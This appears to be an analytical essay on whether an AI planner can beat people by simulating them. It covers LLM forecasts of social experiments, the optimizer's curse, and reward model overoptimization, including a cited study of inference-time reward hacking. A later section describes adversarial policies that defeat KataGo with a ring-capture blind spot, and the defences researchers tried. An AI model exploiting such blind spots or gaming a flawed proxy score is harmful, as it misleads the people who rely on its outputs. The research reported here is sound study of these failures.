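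*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026) updates the 70-experiment study, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. It confirms the strong correlation but adds that GPT-4 systematically overstated the size of effects. The update also covers 15 "megastudies", which are very large experiments that compare many interventions. Correlations were lower for the megastudies, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. Megastudies are closer to a planner's problem because they often test many ways of achieving the same goal. Ranking 20 messages that all encourage people to exercise is harder than predicting which of two unrelated experiments will have the larger effect.

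In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) looked more closely at GPT-4's predictions for 156 of the main comparisons. They counted a prediction as a match if it was within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect, with allowance for statistical uncertainty. GPT-4 matched 58 effects. But many of the real effects were close to zero, so predicting "no effect" every time would have matched 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58.

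GPT-4's predictions did contain some information about the interventions' effects. They matched 16 effects that the constant forecast of zero missed, whereas a model that ignored the interventions would be expected to match one or two of these by chance. The main problem was the scale of the predictions. They reduced the squared error by only 10 percent compared with always predicting zero, but by 66 percent after Shao and colleagues rescaled each one by a factor estimated from the other experiments.

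A planner could make the same correction if it had many real results from similar experiments. Without them, it might correctly predict which of two advertisements would work better but not know whether either was worth the money. It also couldn't assume that a newer model would exaggerate in the same way. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on experiments that told people how widely others shared their concern about climate change. Real people's beliefs about social norms moved by 0.35 standard deviations, but the simulated people's moved by only 0.07.

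### Harder experiments

Survey experiments are a favourable test for AI models, because participants read a text and give an opinion. A planner often needs to know what people will actually do, and how the effect of an action depends on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, which are effects that depend on some other condition, such as an apology that works only if it comes quickly.

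In field experiments, researchers test an intervention in people's normal lives. GPT-4 picked the right conclusion about 78 percent of the time across a few hundred of these experiments, as *The AI interviewer* also notes. Its errors were concentrated in particular studies. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy was close to zero for 18 percent of the conclusions. Topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were especially difficult.

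### Training models on human behaviour

Companies train chatbots to be helpful, which makes them poor at imitating most people. Several groups have therefore trained language models on records of human choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur (2025) by training an open language model on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They presented it as a model that could predict behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in language.

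That claim drew "pointed methodological critiques", according to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025). One concern is that models like Centaur may learn shortcuts. A person who has chosen the left-hand option nine times will probably choose it again, so a model can often predict the tenth choice without understanding the experiment. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, add that much smaller models trained on the same data match much of the accuracy of such models. They also point out that this accuracy comes from families of closely related studies, which are much easier to predict than the effect of a new intervention on a new population.

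*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a more recent model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 social science experiments. Published experiments rarely include each participant's answers, so the researchers created artificial participants whose answers matched the published averages, spreads and effects. They tested Chiron on 15 other experiments and compared it with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

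Chiron's average error in Cohen's d was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the three frontier models. These figures are the source of the claim that Chiron reduces error by 82 to 94 percent. However, the frontier models' errors are so large mainly because their simulated participants give answers that are too similar. In one comparison, each of the three models gave every simulated participant within a condition the same answer. Cohen's d divides the difference between conditions by the spread of answers, so a small spread turns a modest difference into a very large d. Few effects in social science have a d above 1, so always predicting zero would probably have produced a smaller average error than any of the three frontier models did.

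Chiron's advantage is smaller on measures that depend less on the spread:

| Measure | Chiron | Frontier models and untrained base model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in Cohen's d (25 effects) | 0.22 | 0.80 to 3.90 |
| Correlation with human effects (25 effects) | 0.87 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| Correct direction of effect (42 effects) | 90.5% | 78.6% to 83.3% |

The error of 0.80 belongs to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model from which Ye and colleagues built Chiron. Their training cut that error by 72 percent, which is still a large improvement. Chiron was also much better at recognising when an intervention had no significant effect. It did so correctly in 14 cases, compared with two to five for the other models. A planner without this ability could spend a lot of money on actions that work only in simulation.

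The 15 test experiments were new to Chiron, but they were the same type as the ones in its training data, in which people read a short scenario and answer questions about it. The 25 effects also came from only eight studies. Chiron's results show that training can fix much of the exaggeration in this type of experiment, but they provide little evidence about how people behave when they have something to lose.

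### Realistic people, wrong effects

Developers often check a simulation by comparing its answers with real people's, which they can do before anyone has tried an intervention. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations that pass this check also predict the effects of interventions well. They used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions meant to change climate beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental action.

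Three small, older models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary statistical regressions. Their typical error was 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of effects were off by around 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between how realistic the models' answers were and how accurately they predicted effects was only 0.10.

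Li and Ji also imitated a developer who has no experimental results and chooses the prompt that gives the most realistic answers. The prompt chosen this way, which showed the model examples of answers from similar people, made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which asked the model to reason from a psychological theory, made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine cases, but the developer would not have reliably chosen it.

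The models' simulated people seemed to act on their beliefs more than real people do. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39, and with the theory-based prompt it reached 0.75. A model with this flaw might correctly predict that a speech will persuade people but wrongly predict that they'll act on it.

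### Two vaccination trials

Batistoni and colleagues studied actual behaviour, using two trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. In Sweden, one group could earn 200 kronor (about $24) by getting vaccinated, and other groups received information or encouragement. In Ghana, villagers watched a short video, which in some villages offered a cash reward. Official records showed who was vaccinated.

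The researchers gave GPT-4o and four open models a description of each participant and the treatment that person received, and asked for the probability that the person would get vaccinated. Some predicted vaccination rates were wrong by as much as 75 percentage points. Training the four open models on 14 earlier vaccination experiments and surveys removed the largest errors, but their predictions of treatment effects remained erratic. The Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants set aside for testing, while the four models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

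Next, the researchers trained the models on a pilot, which was a fifth of the real trial. This made the simulations look excellent. In most groups, the predicted vaccination rate was now so close to the real one that chance could explain the difference. The effects were another matter:

| Swedish trial | Effect of payment (points) | Typical error over all five treatments (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real result | 4.7 | n/a |
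| Four models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Pilot's own estimates, without a language model | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Assuming no effect | 0 | 2.3 |

The models had reproduced patterns in the pilot data, including those due to chance. In Ghana, they associated the names of particular pilot villages with high vaccination rates, which was of little use elsewhere. In Sweden, they learned to predict fairly well who would get vaccinated, but a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did equally well.

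The models may still have learned something about effects. Both trials were small, so even someone who knew the true effects could have missed the measured results by up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current frontier model might do better. GPT-4o estimated the Swedish payment effect at 4.2 points, close to the measured result, but it may have seen the published study during training.

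### Why past data may not contain the answer

A stronger model would still face part of this problem, because data about people may contain very little information about a new intervention. Vaccination records can show that older or more trusting people are more likely to get vaccinated, but not what effect a payment would have if nobody in the records was offered one. Earlier trials show what other interventions did in other places, and each gives only a few comparisons. A pilot tests the new intervention itself, but as Batistoni and colleagues explain, its random error may be as large as the effect.

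Ordinary records can mislead a model. Suppose companies offer concessions to the FTC mainly when they expect a lawsuit. The agency might then sue more often over deals with concessions than over deals without them, even if every concession made a lawsuit less likely. A model that learned from this history could advise Google never to offer one. Assigning concessions at random would separate their effect from companies' reasons for offering them, but no company is likely to agree to that. Google can't test its offer on a random sample either, because there is only one FTC.

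Models can learn to predict effects well where companies do run thousands of such experiments. Jung and An used headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. They selected pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates and asked models to pick the one with the higher rate. A small open model was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1 percent of the time. After Jung and An trained the small model on clicks from earlier tests, it was right 86.5 percent of the time on later ones.

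The untrained small model tended to favour headlines containing a question, although these got fewer clicks. In one test, 0.27 percent of readers clicked a headline about Batman that ended in a question, and 1.20 percent clicked its rival. Opus and the untrained model both picked the question headline. They seem to have judged what people would say they like, while the small model learned from click data what people choose.

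Every headline in the later tests was new, so the model had to predict the effects. It could do this because it had learned from thousands of similar experiments on the same site's readers. But when Jung and An tried to predict how long people would watch short videos, no model that relied only on text did much better than chance.

An online platform that constantly experiments on its users could build a very good model of how they respond to small changes. Mega-Sundar might therefore predict exactly how shoppers would react to a new eBay logo, but predict the response to the merger no better than an experienced lawyer would.

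### Predicting one person

The most ambitious simulations try to reproduce particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and asked it to answer as that person.

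The first version of the study became famous for a figure of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this was normalised accuracy, and that simulations with only demographic information already reached about 70 percent. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the raw figures for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Dividing each by people's own consistency gives the last column:

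| Method | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

When Opus was given people's demographics, it predicted their answers hardly better than assuming everyone would give the most common answer. When it was given interviews and surveys, it closed about two thirds of the gap between that method and how consistently people repeated their own answers. Predicting one person's answer to a familiar survey question can be easier than predicting the effect of a new policy on a whole country, although individuals are usually harder to predict than groups.

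Predictions were much worse for the economic games, in which participants made decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner who might cheat. Interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus had an average error of 0.29 with both sources, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice. The simulated people were also too "rational", meaning that their choices were closer to the ones that earn the most money. In the five experiments, the simulations ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made them about five times too large.

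Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins captured less individual detail, even though the twins were given each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Accuracy, where 1 is perfect, was 0.748 for these twins, 0.746 for a twin given only demographics, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

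Part of the disagreement comes from different ways of calculating the correlation. Park and colleagues' original study compared answers across questions for each person. Almost everyone likes holidays more than dentist appointments, so a model can score well on this measure without knowing anything about an individual. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether the twins predicted which people would give higher answers. Their questions were also new, whereas Park and colleagues' interviews provided some basis for answering about half of the survey items. The newer model may have helped too. In the latest version of the study, simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the real person more often than they matched a generic simulation. Simulations based on demographics alone did the reverse.

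Twins also make some odd mistakes. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset Peng and colleagues used, found that the twins reproduced most classic psychology experiments but reversed the sunk cost effect, people's tendency to continue with something because they have already paid for it. The twins also responded so strangely to free products that demand didn't always rise as the price fell. Either mistake could matter in a takeover battle, where executives may keep bidding because they have already spent so much.

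Google could hardly ask a commissioner for a two-hour interview, but commissioners' speeches, written opinions and votes are public. Batistoni and colleagues cite evidence that people's earlier choices predict their decisions better than descriptions of their personality or background do. Mega-Sundar would therefore probably learn more from a commissioner's voting record than from a long profile.

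But mega-Sundar needs to know how this commissioner would respond to a concession that nobody has offered before. That means predicting an effect on a specific individual, which is where the evidence for current models is weakest. Even GPT-4, which ranked average effects well, made predictions that correlated only weakly with how those effects actually differed between men and women or between ethnic groups.

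## Choosing among many strategies with an inaccurate model

A planner with an inaccurate model of people might try to compensate by testing more strategies. If it tests a million merger strategies while eBay's lawyers test ten, some of the million should be so good that the planner could pick one out even with poor predictions. Whether this works depends on how accurate the predictions are, how many strategies it tests and what kind of errors the model makes.

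### What selection gains

Each plan has a true value and a predicted value, both measured in standard deviations from the average plan. Assume for now that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. This means roughly that both follow bell curves and that the predictions are as good for extraordinary plans as for ordinary ones. On average, a plan's true value is r times its predicted value. If r is 0.6, a plan with a predicted value of 3 is worth 1.8 on average.

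The planner compares N independent plans and picks the one with the highest prediction. Call the expected size of that highest prediction m(N), which is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution. The planner's average gain over a randomly chosen plan is

expected true gain = r × m(N)

The maximum grows roughly as √(2 ln N), which is very slow. This textbook approximation is also too high for realistic numbers of plans. It gives 5.26 for a million draws, when the right figure is about 4.87. A closer formula, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, is (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which works for up to 100 million draws. The table multiplies its results by three levels of accuracy:

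| Plans compared | m(N) | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.6 | Gain if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 0.97 | 2.92 | 4.38 |

Choosing among ten plans with a model of accuracy r = 0.6 gains almost as much as choosing among a million with r = 0.2, and twelve plans at r = 0.6 would gain slightly more. The gain is proportional to r, so tripling r triples the gain. Achieving the same increase only by considering more plans takes about 100,000 times as many.

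Testing more plans still gives a large advantage if both sides predict equally well. With a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual values, a board that tests ten plans gains 0.92 standard deviations, and a planner that tests a million gains 2.92. If the standard deviation of plan values is $1 billion, that lead is worth $2 billion. The planner would stay ahead of the board unless its own correlation fell below about 0.19. The strongest case for simulation dominance is that a large enough search can compensate for very mediocre predictions.

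However, the plans have to be independent. A million bids that differ only by a dollar are effectively one plan. Also, the relevant r is the correlation across the candidate plans for a single decision, which is likely to be lower than the 0.85 GPT-4 achieved across mostly unrelated experiments.

The planner could instead use its computing power to run more rollouts of each plan. Suppose r would be 0.6 with unlimited rollouts, and single rollouts of the same plan vary ten times as much as average scores vary between plans. With 100 rollouts per plan, r is only 0.42. With 10,000 it is almost 0.6, so further rollouts barely help.

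*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that real AI systems follow a similar rule. The paper studied reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers from examples of which of two answers people prefer. In this study, a model with 70 billion parameters chose between the answers in place of people. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its choices, then had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new questions.

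The best achievable gain, as judged by the large model, rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. In the paper's theory, the gain is limited by whichever runs out first, search or data. Once the planner has searched as far as its data can support, further search is useless or harmful. Collecting more data also improves the gain only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40 percent.

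### The optimizer's curse

The plan with the highest score is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average before anyone chooses. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

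The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. After they corrected an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler 2007), the average disappointment with true values one standard deviation apart was 0.54 rather than 0.22, and the decision maker picked the best option 73 percent of the time.

A large search makes the disappointment much worse. If predictions equal the true value plus independent noise, their standard deviation is 1/r times that of the true values. With r = 0.6, the plan with the highest prediction out of a million has a predicted gain of 8.1 standard deviations of the true values and a real gain of 2.9. With r = 0.2, the predicted gain is 24 and the real gain is 1.

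The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the "curse" is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. In the simple model, the plan with the highest score is still the best choice. But the error matters when the planner compares that plan with an option outside the search, such as not bidding. Suppose the average bid for eBay would lose Google $3 billion, and the actual profit from different bids has a standard deviation of $1 billion. With r = 0.6, the highest-scoring of a million bids would have a predicted profit of $5.1 billion, but Google should expect it to lose about $80 million.

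The curse also distorts the ranking when the model's estimates are less reliable for some plans than others. Suppose mega-Sundar is comparing a conventional bid with a novel one. Before simulating either, it would have guessed that each was worth about zero, give or take $1 billion. The simulation scores the conventional bid at $2 billion, with a typical error of $0.5 billion, and the novel one at $4 billion, with a typical error of $2 billion.

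Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which move each score towards the prior guess, and move more uncertain scores further. The adjustment multiplies each score by the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. For the conventional bid, the multiplier is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, which gives an adjusted value of $1.6 billion. For the novel bid, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, which gives $0.8 billion. The conventional bid is therefore the better choice, even though its original score was half that of the novel bid.

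This adjustment works well if the planner knows how large its errors are. It can estimate them for the kinds of plans companies have tried many times. For a plan unlike anything in its data, it would have to guess, and a search through a million strategies will turn up many such plans.

### When more search makes the choice worse

With normally distributed errors, more search always helps a little. That can change if the model sometimes makes very large errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the human model. Such a plan scores higher than any ordinary plan but is actually two standard deviations worse than average. For all other plans, r is 0.6.

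| Plans compared | Chance of including a flawed plan | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.55 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | −2.00 |

The planner does best when it chooses among around 100 plans. With 10,000, it would do far better choosing at random. The chosen plan's average simulated score keeps rising as the number of plans grows, so nothing inside the simulation would reveal the problem.

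*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. It used a design that Aouad and colleagues later adopted, with a large "gold" reward model in place of people and smaller "proxy" models trained on its judgements. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. As n increased, the gold score of the chosen answer rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

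Gao and colleagues described the gold score with a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the language model normally writes. The constant α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly it becomes misleading. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000. If the gold score peaked at 100 answers, it would return to its starting level at about 5 million answers under this formula.

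They also proved that the gold score could not have fallen if the true scores and the errors were independent and normally distributed. Their main explanation is that selection pushes the answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in training, the proxy may give high scores to answers that are far too long. A model of people could fail in the same way. If regulators have always reacted well to concessions, it might predict that they would welcome an offer with 40 concessions, when real regulators would suspect that something was wrong.

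Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under best-of-n, the true score either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once. It may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so a peak is not inevitable. Their method HedgeTune finds the best value of n, but it requires a sample of answers with known true scores, and a merger planner has few of those.

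The problem comes from the model's errors, not from the search itself. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no scorer does better in best-of-N than one that ranks every answer correctly.

Even a perfect model of the world would not be enough if the planner judged outcomes by the wrong measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows exactly what its actions will cause but has a fixed, imperfect measure of which outcomes are good. It gives conditions under which a very capable agent produces catastrophic results, although one acting at random would be harmless. An agent whose capability is limited by the right amount does better than either. The result depends on the agent's measure containing too little information about what people want, and on most possible outcomes being bad. It is a proof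 about a mathematical model, so it doesn't show how close any real system is to causing a catastrophe this way.

### Errors over many steps

A long plan gives the model many chances to go wrong, because each prediction starts from the result of the last one. Suppose that at every step the model has at most a probability ε of predicting something other than what would really happen. By step t, the simulation has gone astray with probability at most tε. If each step can add up to 1 to the plan's value, the expected error at step t is also at most tε. Over a horizon of H steps, the total is

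error in the plan's value ≤ ε × (1 + 2 + … + H) = ε × H(H + 1)/2

Researchers call results of this kind the simulation lemma. The planner's loss can be up to twice the error bound for a single plan, because it may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one. Both bounds grow with the square of the horizon. With ε at 1 percent, the error is at most 0.55 out of a possible 10 for a ten-step plan, and at most 50.5 out of a possible 100 for a 100-step plan.

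This is a worst case because it assumes that a simulation is worthless after one mistake. The 12 committee members in the computing example speak 240 times in total. If each speech had an independent 1 percent chance of being seriously wrong, 91 percent of the simulated discussions would contain at least one such speech. Most of these errors might not change the vote. The square of the horizon also comes from adding up payoffs at every step. If the only payoff is whether the merger goes through, the error is at most Hε times the value of the deal, and this bound grows in proportion to the horizon.

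A closed-loop planner can start each new simulation from what has happened so far, which removes the accumulated error. But it still chooses each action by looking ahead, so a bad long-range forecast can send it in the wrong direction at the beginning, especially in a chaotic system.

Long plans are also especially vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. Their scores contain more error, so a search over both short and long plans will tend to pick long ones whose errors happened to raise their scores.

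### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Go offers a rare test of whether more search can overcome a planner's blind spot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo Zero does. The researchers trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

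The resulting adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. But it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99 percent for most of the game, and often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games to the adversary. With 4,096 simulations, or "visits", per move, KataGo plays much better than any human, yet the adversary still won 97.3 percent of games. The adversary won 82 percent at 1 million visits and 72 percent at 10 million, but they played only 50 games at each of these two levels, so the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower. On high-end consumer hardware, 10 million visits take over an hour per move.

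Search helped, but very slowly. The network that misjudges the ring also selects the moves to explore and evaluates the resulting positions, so thousands of extra visits repeat the mistake until the search happens to reach the capture itself. A planner that uses one human model for every rollout would have the same problem.

KataGo's developer began to include ring positions in a small share of its training games in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it started to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One was KataGo's continued training on positions from known attacks. Another was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of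 neural network. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, gives an additional result for the December 2023 version of KataGo. In each case, the researchers trained a new attacker for the defended program:

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
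| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some variation on the ring. Another attacker used an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and it won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. The defences made attacks require more computation, and some attacks almost always failed when KataGo searched more. One attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

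These contests are also evidence that simulating an opponent is powerful. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help. It could beat a far stronger player that searched thousands of times as much because it had an almost perfect model of that player. Few planners will have such an accurate model of a person or an agency. The adversary could also practise against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, whereas the FTC would probably remember a trick that had worked on it.

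People can exploit blind spots too. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. Similarly, people could beat a simulating planner that generally out-plans them if they found one situation that it consistently misjudged.

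### Remedies and their costs

A planner can reduce its errors by averaging the predictions of several models (an ensemble). Suppose each model has r = 0.6 and their errors are independent. The average of four has r = 0.83, which raises the expected gain from choosing among a million plans from 2.92 standard deviations to 4.05. Using the same computing power to test 4 million plans with one model would raise it only to 3.08.

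But independent errors are hard to find. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach only r = 0.69, and no number of them can exceed 0.73. Models trained on similar data in similar ways may well make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues' adversary won a few games against two other Go programs it had never encountered. Aouad and colleagues cite a study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation without eliminating it. Running several models also takes more computation, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives this as a reason for using a single model with a pessimistic score.

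Pessimistic scoring lowers a plan's score in proportion to the uncertainty of its prediction. If mega-Sundar subtracted twice the typical error from its prediction for each of its two bids, the conventional bid would score $1 billion and the novel one zero. This protects a planner against plans that look good only because its model is wrong, but it also rejects some excellent plans merely because they are unfamiliar. A planner that used it consistently would mostly choose strategies its opponents had seen before, so it would lose much of the surprise that makes simulation dominance alarming.

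Small real-world trials help more, where they are possible. The planner with a million plans and r = 0.2 gains only 0.97 standard deviations from simulation. If it shortlisted the ten highest-scoring plans and trials revealed the true value of each, its expected gain would rise to about 2.4, so the ten trials would add more than the million simulations did. Gao and colleagues likewise expect that periodically collecting new human feedback and training a new reward model on it would reduce overoptimisation. Their formula suggests that this corrects the errors that appear as answers become unusual, but not the ordinary noise.

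But trials take time and can reveal the strategy to opponents. Small trials may be as noisy as the vaccination pilots were, and trials may be impossible for a one-off decision like the eBay bid.

A planner that can't run trials can still use simulations to look for plans that do reasonably well even if its best model is wrong. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for this called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes running models hundreds or thousands of times to see how plans perform in many plausible futures. Lempert (2019) describes the aim in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* as using computation to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

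*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes the procedure. Analysts propose a strategy, identify groups of futures in which it fails, and work out what it would cost to guard against them. They then revise the strategy and repeat these steps. The study applied the method to pollution control, and *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used it to plan which munitions to buy.

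Mega-Sundar could apply it by simulating three versions of the FTC. One behaves as its best model predicts, another sues more readily, and the third delays every decision by a year. Suppose an aggressive bid is worth $8 billion with the first version, −$2 billion with the second and $1 billion with the third, while a cautious bid is worth $5 billion, $3 billion and $4 billion. If Mega-Sundar relied only on its best model, it would choose the aggressive bid. If it considered the other two versions equally likely, it would need to be more than about 57 percent confident in its best model for the aggressive bid to be worth more on average.

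The cautious bid gives up $3 billion if the best model is right. It also protects only against the scenarios that someone thought to include. The developer of KataGo did not include the ring attack in KataGo's training until Wang and colleagues discovered it, and a merger planner could just as easily leave out the reaction that would defeat its plan.

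## Forecasting institutions with incomplete information

A planner can also miss the decisive reaction because it lacks a fact about the other side. Suppose an AI is seeking a licence from a ministry for a mining company, and has read every law, speech and past decision it could find. The outcome may still depend on something outside those documents. The minister may have privately promised a coalition partner to refuse. Custom may require a certain retired official to approve the licence first. The minister may be abroad that week, leaving a deputy to chair the meeting. An inspector may have noticed dead fish in the river but not yet told anyone.

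Companies and armies have similar gaps in their records. For example, a takeover bid can fail because two of the target's directors have stopped speaking to each other, and an attack can succeed because the defenders' trucks are all listed in the inventory but have flat batteries.

Facts like these can be worth more than any amount of computing. Suppose one of two deputies, each equally likely, will chair the ministry's meeting. An ambitious application would earn $10 million under the first deputy and lose $6 million under the second, while a modest one would earn $4 million under either. The ambitious application averages $2 million, so the planner submits the modest one. More simulations would only confirm that choice. If the planner knew who would chair, it could submit the better application in each case and average $7 million, so a phone call that settled the question would be worth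 up to $3 million.

### Errors that more thought can't remove

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among cases that look identical in the data. Learning error is the difference between the prediction and the true average for those cases. If 60 of every 100 applications that look like the mining company's succeed, the best possible forecast is 60 percent. A planner that forecasts 75 percent has a learning error, which a better model or more past cases could correct. But even with a correct forecast of 60 percent, the outcome of this application is still uncertain.

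"Irreducible" here means irreducible given the facts the planner has. If the planner learned who will chair the meeting, it could split the identical-looking applications into two groups, and both would be easier to predict. Other facts, such as an illness that will keep the minister at home next month, don't exist yet when the planner makes its forecast.

The framework grew out of the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a study of thousands of American families with children born around 2000 to test how well researchers could predict people's lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams built models to predict six outcomes, including school grades and eviction. To predict grades at age 15, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family from the child's first nine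 years, and they could train their models on the actual grades of 2,121 children.

The best model of grades explained 19 percent of the variation (an R² of 0.19), so its typical error was only 10 percent smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child. Across the six outcomes, the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on their technique, which suggests that more sophisticated methods would not have helped much.

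Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. One girl, Bella, had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly, after the last survey that the models could use. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but got 1.75, because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. Lola did much better than predicted. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when her mother was involved in illegal activities, and no survey had asked about neighbours like that. Hennessey had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the most negative answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes called the police.

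A planner would face the same problems in forecasting a ministry. Officials fall ill or resign after the forecast is made, and two of them may be friends without any record of it. A database that lists an official as "opposed" may not show whether that person has mild doubts or would resign over the issue.

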